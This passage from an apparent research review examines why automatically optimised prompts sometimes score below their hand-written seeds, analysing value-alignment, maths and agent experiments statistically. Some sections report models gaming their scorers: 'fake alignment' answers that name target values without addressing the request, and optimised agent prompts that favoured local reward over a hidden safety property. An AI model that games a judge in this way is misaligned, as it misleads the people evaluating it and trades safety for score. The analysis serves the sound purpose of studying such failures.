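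The researchers concluded that automatic optimisation does not reliably help here, and they used the hand-written prompts for everything else. They did not identify the cause, but selection noise seems the most likely one. With the same spread as before, the best of ten equally good prompts would score about 0.027 above their average on all 25 dilemmas, and about 0.07 above it on a batch of four. These figures overstate the effect because they treat the errors as independent. Still, differences of that size could easily hide a real loss of 0.04, especially as the seed was already a careful prompt and many rewrites may have been worse. The paper reports only the scores on the evaluation dilemmas, so readers cannot tell whether the winner had beaten the seed during the search.

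Nothing in this explanation is particular to values. The same search on 25 medical questions would run the same risk.

### Gains with OPRO

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, report consistent gains from optimisation, partly on the same Schwartz values. They looked for a single instruction that would make a model's answers to any request reflect several values at once, and they used five sets of values. The "Confucian" set combines benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the "liberal" set combines universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Two more sets contain four values each, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, and the fifth combines those eight.

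The test for each set used 800 requests that were not used for optimisation. GPT-4o scored how well the answers conformed to the values on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison included the bare request, the request with plain instructions to follow the values, URIAL (a human-written prompt with example conversations), OPRO, and PICACO, the paper's own optimiser.

| Target model and values | Bare request | Plain instructions | URIAL | OPRO | PICACO |
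|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Confucian | 3.411 | 3.306 | 3.622 | 3.713 | 3.788 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, liberal | 2.661 | 2.728 | 3.030 | 2.961 | 3.135 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, helpful and harmless | 3.891 | 4.082 | 4.097 | 4.286 | 4.257 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, helpful | 3.891 | 4.247 | 4.164 | 4.287 | 4.287 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, harmless | 3.891 | 4.032 | 4.087 | 4.153 | 4.173 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Confucian | 3.288 | 3.164 | 3.530 | 3.437 | 3.471 |
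| Llama-3.1-8B, liberal | 2.671 | 2.653 | 3.030 | 2.925 | 2.987 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpful and harmless | 3.978 | 3.977 | 4.085 | 4.114 | 4.110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpful | 3.978 | 3.952 | 4.079 | 4.104 | 4.118 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | 3.978 | 3.989 | 4.073 | 4.095 | 4.112 |

OPRO's prompts scored higher than the bare request in all ten comparisons, by 0.26 to 0.40 points on GPT-3.5-Turbo and by 0.12 to 0.25 on Llama-3.1-8B. The bare request may not have been OPRO's seed, so these differences do not strictly measure $\Delta_T$. But OPRO's prompts also scored higher than the plain instructions in all ten, and a person writing a prompt by hand would probably start with one of these two baselines. The results are evidence against the idea that prompt search generally fails on value-laden tasks.

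The ten comparisons are not independent, however. For each model, the bare request has the same score in the helpful, harmless and combined rows, which suggests these rows use the same requests and scoring.

Plain instructions scored below the bare request in five of the ten comparisons. Three of the drops were under 0.03, but on the Confucian values both models lost more than 0.1 points. Asking for values in a prompt can lower the score even without an automatic search for better prompts. Jiang and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with nearly half the baseline methods than with the bare request. They suggest that smaller models are more prone to bias or less able to understand instructions and balance competing values.

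URIAL, a good human-written prompt, was harder to beat. It outscored OPRO in three comparisons, all on Schwartz values, using the liberal set on both models and the Confucian set on Llama-3.1-8B. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ, since MIPROv2 had to improve on an expert's prompt with only 25 dilemmas, whereas OPRO's clearest gains were over requests with no guidance or simple guidance.

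The ranking of the prompts changed on new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues took 72 requests from another collection, including creative writing and replies to online threads, and reused the prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo. OPRO's lead over the bare request shrank from 0.30 on both sets of values in the main test to 0.04 on the Confucian values (3.530 against 3.491) and 0.06 on the liberal ones (3.262 against 3.206). URIAL fell far below the bare request, to 2.648 and 2.726, perhaps because its example conversations suited ordinary questions much better than creative writing. Human-written prompts can therefore also do worse when the task changes, and here URIAL, which was written by people, lost far more than OPRO.

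DRPO (Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization) is an earlier method closer to PromptAgent. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes it as using Monte Carlo tree search, PromptAgent's planning method, to find instructions that align a model without retraining it. The survey presents both methods as examples of tree search improving models' capabilities or their alignment with human values. Its report on DRPO is positive but gives little evidence, with no scores and no indication of how often the optimised prompts did worse than the seed prompt.

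### Answers that name a value without acting on it

Jiang and colleagues read answers that scored well on Schwartz values and found that some were not relevant to the request. These answers named the intended values and added generic remarks about them. Jiang and colleagues call this "fake alignment" and describe it as overfitting to the target values or to the scoring model. For helpfulness and harmlessness, higher scores generally did mean better answers.

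To correct for this, they multiplied the conformity scores on the Confucian and liberal sets by a relevance score, which a language model also judged. This score is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that a contribution to a conversation should be relevant. If relevance runs from 0 to 1, for example, an answer full of talk about tradition might score 4.5 for conformity but only 0.5 for relevance, giving a weighted score of 2.25. A plainer answer with 3.5 for conformity and 0.9 for relevance would rank higher, at 3.15.

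The Confucian and liberal scores in the table already include this correction, so OPRO's gains there don't come simply from naming values. The correction may also explain why plain instructions did so badly on the Confucian set, if they led models to recite the values and neglect the request. The main results give only the corrected scores, so they don't show how much the correction lowered each method's score.

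PICACO tries to prevent the problem during the search as well. It starts from total correlation, a quantity from information theory:

$$\mathrm{TC}_e(V,y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_e(v_k;y\mid x)-I_e(V;y\mid x).$$

Here $e$ is the instruction, $x$ the request, $y$ the answer and $V$ the set of values $v_1,\dots,v_K$. Each $I_e$ measures how much the answer reveals about a value, or about the whole set. The search cannot calculate this directly, so it maximises an approximate lower bound. The part that depends on the instruction is the average, over requests and answers, of

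$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_\omega(v_k\mid x,y)-\log q_\phi(s\mid x,y).$$

The first term rewards answers that GPT-4o-mini judges to reflect each value. The second penalises answers that copy unnecessary content from $s$, a text that illustrates the values. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. In each of ten rounds, PICACO collects answers that score well on this measure and then looks for an instruction that makes such answers more likely.

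When Jiang and colleagues removed the penalty for superficial answers, performance dropped on all three value sets they tried (Confucian, liberal, and the combined helpful and harmless set). Discouraging such answers therefore improves the search. The experiment does not show that searching without the penalty produces prompts worse than the seed prompt, and OPRO's results suggest that it usually doesn't have to.

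The scores also depend on whether GPT-4o can be trusted as a judge. Jiang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 as a second judge, and PICACO kept its lead over four strong baselines, including OPRO, on most dimensions. They also replaced the evaluator inside the search with Moonshot-V1-8k, a weaker model from another family, and PICACO still beat OPRO. Three people also judged answers, and their highest agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

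These checks make it unlikely that PICACO's lead comes from the bias of a single model. They support OPRO's gain over the bare request less directly, because the reported comparisons with the second judge and second evaluator concern PICACO's lead over other methods.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* found a related gap between models' reasoning and their advice. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement, but its advice took no position on them. Security and universalism carried over into the advice more often. With hand-written prompts, reasoning before answering lowered GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 0.4511 to 0.4219 on the full set of dilemmas. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, it lowered the scores of three out of four models and raised only Gemini-3-Flash's.

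More reflection on values would not have helped most of these models. This matters for prompt search because an optimiser model could easily respond to a failure on values by telling the target model to reflect on them. The researchers got larger and more consistent gains by having other models check and rewrite the finished advice than by correcting the reasoning that led to it.

An automatic search can target the gap directly if the judge checks for it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an agent that revised prompts for models writing short reflections on the values at stake in a document. The most common reason for rejecting a reflection was that the model had named a concern in its analysis but not cited it in the reflection. Another recurring failure was summarising the document without engaging with its values. The agent tested each edit on fresh documents, using a judge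 whose instructions had been fixed, and settled on a prompt for each model after up to about ten revisions. That judge agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time.

Whether a search selects against hollow answers, which name a value without acting on it, depends on the score. The relevance-blind conformity score can rank such an answer highest and so hide the loss. Under the macro-F1 measure that MIPROv2 used, the same answer gets a 0 for that value, which counts as a mismatch if the model had said it would encourage the value. Hollow answers could explain the fall from 0.4273 to 0.3848, but if so, the search should have selected against them, and chance in the selection must also have contributed. Researchers have observed this failure in several settings, but its role in MIPROv2's loss is conjecture.

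### Trade-offs between values

A search that optimises only the average score across several values can raise it by lowering the score on one of them. If a rewrite improves three of four values by 0.4 points each and lowers the fourth by 0.8, the average rises by 0.1. People who care most about the fourth value get a worse prompt, while others may find the trade acceptable. Maths problems don't cause this kind of disagreement, because nobody would argue for accepting a wrong answer in place of a right one.

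Jiang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by increasing the number of helpful and harmless values from two to eight. Average conformity tended to fall as the number grew. They also measured how much scores varied between values, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores for separate values divided by their mean). PICACO had higher averages and more even scores than Modular Pluralism, which draws on several models trained to represent different communities.

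So it is harder to satisfy many values in one prompt. But this test did not include OPRO, and it does not show a search improving one value while worsening another. OPRO's own results also give little sign of this problem, since on both models its gain over the bare request was about as large on the combined set as on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, or larger. PICACO is mainly meant for values that do not conflict. For pairs that do, such as tradition and hedonism, the paper gives case studies in which the answers incorporate both values.

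A search can do harm when the scored goal conflicts with another goal. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for teams of models whose local reward could conflict with a safety property hidden from them. The researchers tested an original version, in which visible labels were related to safety, and another in which that relationship was reversed. In one experiment, the optimised prompts raised the rate at which models preserved their local reward from 39.5% to about 79%. They also led to more unsafe choices in the original version and fewer in the reversed one.

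Another model, Command R7B, gained 11.5 points from optimisation in the reversed version. The reported difference between versions was 12 points, which implies a change of about −0.5 in the original. Whether the same kind of search looked very useful or useless therefore depended on a relationship hidden from the models. This is evidence about trade-offs, but it doesn't test what happens when people disagree about values, because the researchers had fixed what counted as safe.

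One remedy is to prevent the optimiser from sacrificing certain requirements for gains elsewhere. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a paper on measuring trade-offs between values, used prompt search to write its test material. In the first stage, prompts for writing scenes scored 95 on average with MIPROv2 and worked examples, against 91 with COPRO and no examples. This compares the two optimisers with each other, not with a seed prompt. The second stage optimised prompts to produce actions expressing a given value. An action scored zero if it was longer than 50 words or a single sentence, or not in the first person. This strongly discourages violations, but the search still maximised an average, so a prompt that produced a few violations could in principle still win if the other actions improved enough.

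Scores that combine several measures can also be hard to compare across studies. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compares prompting strategies on four tasks that involve ethical judgement or refusing harmful requests. It rescales each measure so that the worst strategy tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. According to the paper, the combined score can rank strategies only within the same study.

A simple average of two rescaled measures shows why. Prompt A gets 80% on ethical judgement and 60% on refusals, while prompt B gets 70% and 66%. If these are the only prompts, each scores 1 on the measure where it is best and 0 on the other, so both average 0.5. If a prompt C with 40% and 63% is added, B's rescaled score on ethical judgement rises from 0 to 0.75, which raises its average to 0.875, while A's average stays at 0.5. B now leads, though neither A nor B has changed. A prompt search keeps adding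 candidates, so a score of this type would be a poor way to decide whether a rewrite had beaten the seed.

A target for several values can also mislead when it measures only the direction of change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes a method for values that ordinary prompt changes fail to shift enough. It chooses the reasoning instruction $r$ that maximises

$$\cos\left(\Delta v(r),\,v_{\text{target}}\right),$$

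where $\Delta v(r)$ is the change in the model's ten value scores when it reasons under $r$, and $v_{\text{target}}$ is the desired set of scores. The cosine compares the direction of the change with the direction of the target and ignores where the model started. If two scores are already at their target of 1 and an instruction raises both to 1.5, the cosine is a perfect 1, although the model has moved away from the target. Applying the method only to values that still need to shift reduces this risk. The example follows from the formula, and is not an observed failure.

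Finally, an apparent trade-off can result from a limit on response length. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* found that optimised prompts raised exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA by 21 to 34 points but lowered the validity of citations, which the score did not measure, by 10.7 to 41.6 points. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before giving its formatted answer, and a limit of 200 tokens (short pieces of text) cut off many responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the loss in content was below one point. Answers to moral dilemmas can also be long, so researchers who find one value declining should first check whether responses were cut off.

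### Disputed labels treated as errors

PromptAgent and GEPA learn from the target model's failures. On a value-laden task, the stored answer may be one annotator's opinion. If the model gives a different opinion that many people share, the optimiser receives the same signal as when the model makes a mistake.

As a prompt improves, disagreement between annotators accounts for a larger share of its recorded errors. Suppose 80% of the examples have an agreed answer. People split 60 to 40 on the other 20%, and the label for each of those comes from one person chosen at random. A prompt that gets 90% of the agreed cases right and always gives the majority view on the divided ones will be marked wrong on 16% of the examples. Half of these are real mistakes, and in the other half the annotator held the minority view. If the prompt improves to 98% on the agreed cases, real mistakes fall to 1.6% of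 the examples but disagreements stay at 8%, so they make up five out of six recorded errors.

With a good seed prompt, most of the criticisms in a PromptAgent search would then address a fault that does not exist. The validation set offers some protection, because a rewrite that favours minority views would match fewer of the set's labels on average. But the search would have worse rewrites to choose from, which is when a rewrite that scores best by chance is most likely to be worse than the seed.

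Storing the majority view as the correct answer removes the random labels, but whether a higher score is an improvement then depends on the prompt's purpose. If people split 60 to 40 on a dilemma and the model's answers under the seed prompt split the same way, the seed prompt scores 60% against majority labels. A rewrite that always gives the majority view scores 100%. The rewrite is better if the aim is to give the answer most people accept, but worse if the aim is to reflect the range of opinion, because the share of majority answers was exactly right and is now 40 points too high.

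For values that prompts cannot shift, *Do LLMs Have Values?* proposes training on pairs of answers and preferring the one whose values are closer to the distribution found among people. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. A prompt search could also use this distance as a score that respects the range of opinion. In the example, with the two answers one unit apart, the distance is 0 for the seed and 0.4 for the rewrite.

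Some results fit the disputed-label explanation but don't test it. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers with human labels for moral themes in tweets. With a simple prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 missed 58% of the tweets people had labelled as concerning authority. Prompt engineering generally helped, raising F1 by up to 0.078, but it made some models worse on some themes. The paper presents this as a sign of fundamental limits in how language models reason about morality.

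The labels may be part of the reason. BERT, a much smaller and older model that learns from labelled examples, scored 0.742 on authority against Sonnet 4's 0.489, but only 0.603 in an out-of-domain version. BERT's lead probably came partly from learning how these annotators used the label. An optimiser shown misclassified tweets from the same dataset might learn this too, and its prompt would then score better on that dataset without necessarily recognising morality any better.

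MIPROv2's loss in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* is inconclusive because the labels were the model's own statements, not people's opinions. Those statements also varied when the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about 50 dilemmas in several wordings. On the three-point scale, 92.3% of its labels matched the most common answer, compared with 84.9% on a five-point scale. Most of the variation was in how strongly the model endorsed a value rather than whether it endorsed it.

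The role of disputed labels thus remains conjecture. A direct test would run the same search on cases where annotators agree and on cases where they disagree, using the same number of examples for each and a validation set large enough to remove most of the selection noise. If disputed labels matter, the search on disputed cases should still produce prompts that score below the seed prompt more often than the search on agreed cases.

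## Experiments on tasks with checkable answers

A program can mark a maths answer by comparing two numbers, so when an optimised prompt does worse than its seed on maths problems, the cause can't be a judge's view of values or an annotator's minority opinion. The remaining explanations are selection noise, a mismatch between validation and test cases, and a search that never produced a good prompt. If optimisation makes prompts worse on these tasks too, disputed values are not a necessary cause of reverse optimisation.

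Most of the experiments in this section mark answers exactly or by a fixed formula. The exceptions are the deep-research agent study, in which language models judge the reports, and one of the five tasks in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, which a judge also marks.

### A seed that asks for the answer before the working

*Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss. Starting from its official seed prompt, GEPA reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 23.81% to 13.50%. These percentages match 314 and 178 correct answers out of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. If Liu and colleagues used the whole set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. The fall is nearly seven times that, so the choice of test questions cannot explain it.

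The seed tells the model to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with a field for the final answer followed by one for the working. A language model writes from left to right, so it gives the answer before it has done any working. In the paper's example, Tom has two bags of three apples, and the model enters 8 as the answer and then writes "2 x 3 = 8" as its working. Liu and colleagues report that a well-formed seed scores about 85%.

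GEPA's optimiser model read failures like this one and kept proposing fixes for bad reasoning. It suggested step-by-step instructions, then better arithmetic, then a clearer output format, then more emphasis on calculation, while accuracy stayed between 12% and 15%. By the seventh round the prompt told the model to explain its reasoning in detail before answering, but the order of the fields had not changed. Liu and colleagues classified the causes that the optimiser proposed in four configurations, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the target, and found that no proposal mentioned field order.

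They conclude that the true cause was not among the explanations the optimiser model would generate, and that a stronger optimiser would not fix this. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Their two optimiser models were Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both weak by 2026 standards, and a more capable model might well detect that the answer comes first.

A missed diagnosis explains why the search did not repair the bad seed, but not why the final prompt scored ten points lower. GEPA keeps the seed in its pool, so a seed that was really ten points better than its rewrites should usually have won. The paper's drawing of a search tree shows the seed at 13% and the rewrites at 10% to 15%. If those are validation scores from the actual run, the seed looked no better than its rewrites during the search, and the gap appears only against the separate baseline of 23.81%. Some difference between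 the two measurements could then account for part of the fall. But the drawing may be only schematic. The case is strong evidence that GEPA can fail to repair a bad seed, and weaker evidence that the search itself lowered the score by ten points.

Liu and colleagues built another optimiser, VISTA, to avoid this problem. One language model lists suspected causes of the failures, each with a category label, and another rewrites the prompt separately for each cause. VISTA tries all the rewrites on the same small batch and sends only the one with the largest gain to the validation set. The label stays attached to the prompt, so later rounds have a record of which kinds of repair worked. Most suspected causes come from a list of common failure types the researchers compiled, but in a small share of cases the model proposes causes without it.

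VISTA also occasionally starts from a blank prompt instead of the current one. It runs one training example, writes a new prompt based on the raw output and any formatting error, and repeats until the output has a readable format. It then tests the new prompt against the current one.

From the same defective seed, VISTA reached 87.57%. Most of the improvement over 23.81% must come from removing the defect, since a well-formed seed already gets about 85%. Either change could have removed it, because a fresh start discards the field order along with the rest of the seed, and a list that includes structural faults identifies the defect almost directly. Whoever compiled the list presumably knew about this defect, so the result doesn't show whether VISTA would find a fault that nobody had anticipated.

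Optimisers can sometimes recover from a bad seed prompt. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimisers from deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. The seed for classifying tweets, for example, included an instruction to lean towards "negative". The weak prompts averaged 31.12%, and GEPA raised this to 70.91%. An instruction to lean one way is easier to notice in a prompt than the order of two fields, and the errors it produces all point in the same direction, which may be why GEPA could correct it.

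In the same experiment, adding worked examples to the weak prompts without changing the instructions lowered the average to 29.65%, about 1.5 points below the seed. *ESPO* attributes this small loss to examples that amplified the misleading instruction. As in the GSM8K case, the method could not change the part of the prompt that was wrong.

### Competition maths: a training gain that disappeared

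Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, let a language model run the whole search. Their system, ReASearch, gives an agent tools for testing prompts and analysing errors. The agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) decides what to try, when to use some of its budget for validation and when to go back to an earlier version. One task was AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For this task, the target model was GPT-4.1 mini, and the agent had 45 problems for training and 45 for validation.

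During this search, the agent added advice about particular areas of maths to the prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but the validation score was 50.2%, below the baseline's 51.1%, so the search appears to have made the prompt worse.

The target model attempted each validation problem five times, and its score fell by only two answers, from 115 correct out of 225 to 113. If the training figures come from one pass over the 45 training problems, the gain there was three problems, from 27 to 30. Either change could easily be luck. The result is decent evidence that the added advice did not help, but almost no evidence that it hurt.

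The agent drew a firmer conclusion, writing in its notes that "domain-specific additions hurt validation generalization even when they help train", and spent the rest of the search removing material. After 16 candidates, a simple baseline was still among the prompts with the best validation scores. The agent then submitted a new prompt that it had not validated. This prompt combined the strengths of the candidate that scored best in training with targeted fixes, and left out the additions that the agent blamed for overfitting.

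| Prompt for AIME | Test accuracy | Correct answers out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 46.0% | 69 |
| GEPA's prompt | 50.7% | 76 |
| Best-validated prompt in the ReASearch run | 49.3% | 74 |
| Final prompt from ReASearch | 52.0% | 78 |

The test set was the 30 problems of the 2025 competition, again with five attempts at each. The figures for the original prompt, GEPA and ReASearch are averages over three runs, while the best-validated prompt comes from the single run described. The search as a whole raised the score by six points, and the apparent loss came from an intermediate candidate that the agent rejected.

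Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's understanding of what generalises was a better guide than validation scores, because its final prompt beat the prompt with the highest validation score. However, it won by only four answers out of 150. Accuracy also dropped from 52% to about 50% when the agent could read its individual validation results instead of just the total. They describe this as clear overfitting, which is plausible, but the difference is only about three answers.

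On HotpotQA, the agent re-ran validation for its best prompt and got a score 4.2 points lower. The marking is exact, but the target model was set to vary its answers, so a prompt may lead after one run because of luck (the winner's curse). The agent then noted that it would need consistent improvements of three to five points before trusting a change. The advice it rejected on AIME had changed validation accuracy by less than one point.

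### A judged study with separate topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* uses a judge, so its scores could in principle carry the judge's biases. It belongs with the other experiments because its questions have correct answers and because the researchers kept the topics of the search and the test strictly apart. They optimised two prompts with GEPA, one for a model that plans the research and writes the report and one for a model that searches for sources. The score for each report was

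$$R=g\,(w_1\,\text{link}+w_2\,\text{relevance}+w_3\,\text{support}+w_4\,\text{numbering}).$$

The factor $g$ checks the answer, and a wrong answer reduces the whole score to zero. The check starts with an exact text match and uses a language model only if simpler tests fail. The terms in brackets measure whether the cited pages exist, are about the claim and support it, and whether the references have correct numbers. Language models judge relevance and support.

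The questions came from news articles. The feedback and validation sets covered 12 topics each and the test set covered 254, with no topic in more than one set. The winning prompts raised the validation score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, but raised the test score by only 0.079. Judging by the validation score alone would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

The optimiser had also written many training questions into the prompts, with their answers and source addresses. This material made up 52% of the words in the planning prompt and 39% in the search prompt. It is unlikely to explain the inflated validation score, because the validation questions shared no topics with the training questions. The researchers then tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, where the memorised answers should help most. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and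 the score for correct answers was 0.92 under both the old and the new prompts.

They also wrote 96 new questions on the training topics. Scores rose by 0.071 on topics whose answers appeared in the prompts and by 0.154 on the others. Some of the memorised entries did not match the stored answers. The memorised text apparently did not help and may have done slight harm, so selection noise is the most likely reason for the gap.

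Repeating the search supports this. The researchers ran it three times with different random seeds (starting values for the random choices, unrelated to the seed prompt).

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Each test gain is clearly above zero on 500 tasks, so in the main experiment the gains shrank but did not reverse. The difference between the two columns ranges from about 0.03 to 0.16, as one would expect if it depended mostly on luck.

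Bias in the judge does not seem to explain the gains either. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with it on 80% of the questions about support, though agreement on relevance was weaker after correcting for chance. On 12 test tasks, the gain was 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different company, and 0.069 when scored by the original judges. These checks were small, but they suggest that the gains were not specific to judges from one model family.

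One variant of the experiment came close to a reversal. GEPA normally received feedback that listed each weak citation score with the judge's reasons. When the researchers replaced this with a single number, the validation score still rose by 0.040, averaged over two runs, but the score on 120 test tasks fell by 0.021. In one of those runs, GEPA accepted no rewrites. If that run's change counts as zero on both measures, the other run gained 0.080 on validation and lost 0.042 on the test. The variation between individual tasks in the main experiment implies a standard error of about 0.029 for 120 tasks, so the 0.042 loss is about 1.4 standard errors.

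The comparison between kinds of feedback is more persuasive than the loss itself, since the three variants with itemised feedback gained between 0.059 and 0.079 on the same test tasks. With only a total score, the optimiser has to guess what went wrong. In the GSM8K search, it was given the failures in full and still misidentified the cause. In both cases the rewrites had little to do with the real fault, so the selection step had to choose among changes that were mostly useless or harmful.

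### Larger models and other optimisers

Searching for a better prompt can help less when the target model already understands the task. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. EvoPrompt combines and alters existing prompts, ProTeGi rewrites them in response to written criticism, and BPO rewrites them using a small model trained in advance on human feedback. Two of the four datasets involved classification. The other two involved summarising dialogues and simplifying sentences, and the outputs were scored automatically by their overlap with human-written versions. These scores are imperfect proxies for quality, but they don't rely on a language model's judgement.

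Four of the 24 combinations of model, optimiser and dataset ended below their starting score. The largest drop was on AG's News, a task of sorting articles by topic, where DeepSeek V3 fell from 84.6% to 83.8% with BPO, or four fewer correct answers on 500 test articles. All four drops are well within the noise, because starting scores varied by more than this with what was apparently the same initial prompt. Gemini scored 55.6%, 56.4% and 57.6% on SST-5 before the three optimisers ran.

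Three of them came from BPO, as one would expect if they reflect a real effect. Zhou and colleagues describe BPO as rewriting the prompt five times without using task scores to choose among candidates. EvoPrompt, which picks the best performer on the training data, ended above its starting score in all eight combinations.

EvoPrompt raised accuracy on SST-5 by 12% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 5.9% on the 72B version and 1.1% on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. These are relative increases, so the 1.1% is a rise from 56.0% to 56.6%. Zhou and colleagues point out that the optimised prompts mostly swapped synonyms or added small cues, such as the words "news article". Such cues can help a small model, but a large one can infer them from the text.

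However, model size alone doesn't determine how much prompt optimisation helps. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 35.6% to 53.3% with ReASearch and to 42.2% with GEPA. A large model evidently has much more to learn from its prompt when operating a computer through many steps than when sorting news articles. The small gains that Zhou and colleagues found are therefore better evidence about easy, familiar tasks than about large models in general.

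The choice of optimiser matters as well. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve other agents by editing their entire programs, including prompts, tools and control code. They compared eight optimiser set-ups on five tasks, including GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and often need tools. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 120 runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini as the target model. One set-up was GEPA, and another could edit only the components that GEPA can edit, so the two differed in search method but not in what they could edit.

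Ursekar and colleagues found that the instructions given to the optimiser strongly affected how much the results varied and how well improvements carried over between tasks. The agents also tended to edit prompts even when they were free to rewrite code. The three runs capture variation in what an optimiser does, but not variation in the scores. Ursekar and colleagues therefore recommend that later work evaluate each version several times. Without repeated evaluations, a low score in a single run is hard to interpret. They also re-tested some of the best programs with other target models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this tests whether improvements transfer between models, not how much scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated.

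### Recoveries, regressions and a paired test

A change in average accuracy conceals how many individual answers changed. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* counts them. Let $R$ be the number of recoveries, the test cases that the seed got wrong and the new prompt gets right, and let $G$ be the number of regressions, the cases that went from right to wrong. Then

$$N=R-G,\qquad C=R+G,$$

where $N$ is the net change and $C$ is the churn, the total number of cases whose result changed. A prompt that fixes two answers and breaks none has the same net change as one that fixes ten and breaks eight, but a user who relied on those eight answers would notice the difference.

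These counts also show how strong the evidence for a loss is. Suppose a seed and a winning prompt both answer the same 200 test cases. Thirty cases recover and 42 regress, so accuracy falls by 12 cases, or 6 points. The other 128 cases came out the same under both prompts, so they do not favour either one. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 72 changed cases would be as likely to recover as to regress. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

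$$\chi^2=\frac{(G-R)^2}{G+R}=\frac{(42-30)^2}{72}=2.0.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.16, meaning that if the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The six-point loss on 200 cases is therefore weak evidence that the prompts differ in quality.

The same loss would be convincing if fewer cases had changed in either direction. If two cases had recovered and 14 had regressed, accuracy would again fall by 6 points, but $\chi^2$ would be $144/16=9$ and the p-value about 0.003. Judging a reversal therefore requires the counts of recovered and regressed cases as well as the two accuracies.

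Despite the p-value of 0.16, the new prompt in the first example could still be worse than the seed. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 2, so someone choosing between them should still prefer the seed. If recoveries and regressions continued at the same rates, $\chi^2$ would grow in proportion to the number of cases and pass the usual 5% threshold at about 385 cases. A study would need nearly 800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of this size.

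*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* applied the counts to its own optimiser, RFDPO (Reflective Feedback-Driven Prompt Optimization), in which GPT-5 rewrites the prompt for up to three rounds. From the second round on, GPT-5 receives a list of the cases that its previous edit recovered and regressed, with the text of the sections it had changed. The list covers the validation set as well as the feedback set, so a high validation score may reflect edits tailored to the validation cases. The table gives the test-set results, with p-values from the exact McNemar test, which is more reliable for small counts.

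| Task and target model | Test cases | Recovered | Regressed | Change in accuracy (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −3.3 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| IFBench (following instructions), GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +4.8 | 0.75 |
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.013 |
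| MMLU (exam questions in six subjects), GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 | 0.11 |
| PUPA (hiding personal details), GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +10.5 | 0.34 |
| PUPA, GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |

Only two of the nine results clearly differ from no change, and both are gains. One is on PUPA, the task that uses a judge. On Hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, more than a third of the answers changed, but the net loss was one correct answer. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs.

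RFDPO returned an edited prompt in 17 searches, counting the MMLU subjects separately. The validation score rose in 12 of these, but the test score fell in three of the 12: AIME, Hearsay with GPT-4o-mini, and MMLU computer security with GPT-4o-mini. This is the pattern of reverse optimisation, but each loss was a single test case, so any of the three could have gone the other way on a second run.

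RFDPO also lacks GEPA's protection for the seed prompt. It accepts every rewrite as the starting point for the next round, and after the first rewrite it can no longer return the seed. In two searches, the returned prompt scored below the seed on validation but above it on the test set, by one case in one search and two in the other. This reversal reflects the small validation sets (25 questions each) more than any benefit from ignoring validation scores.

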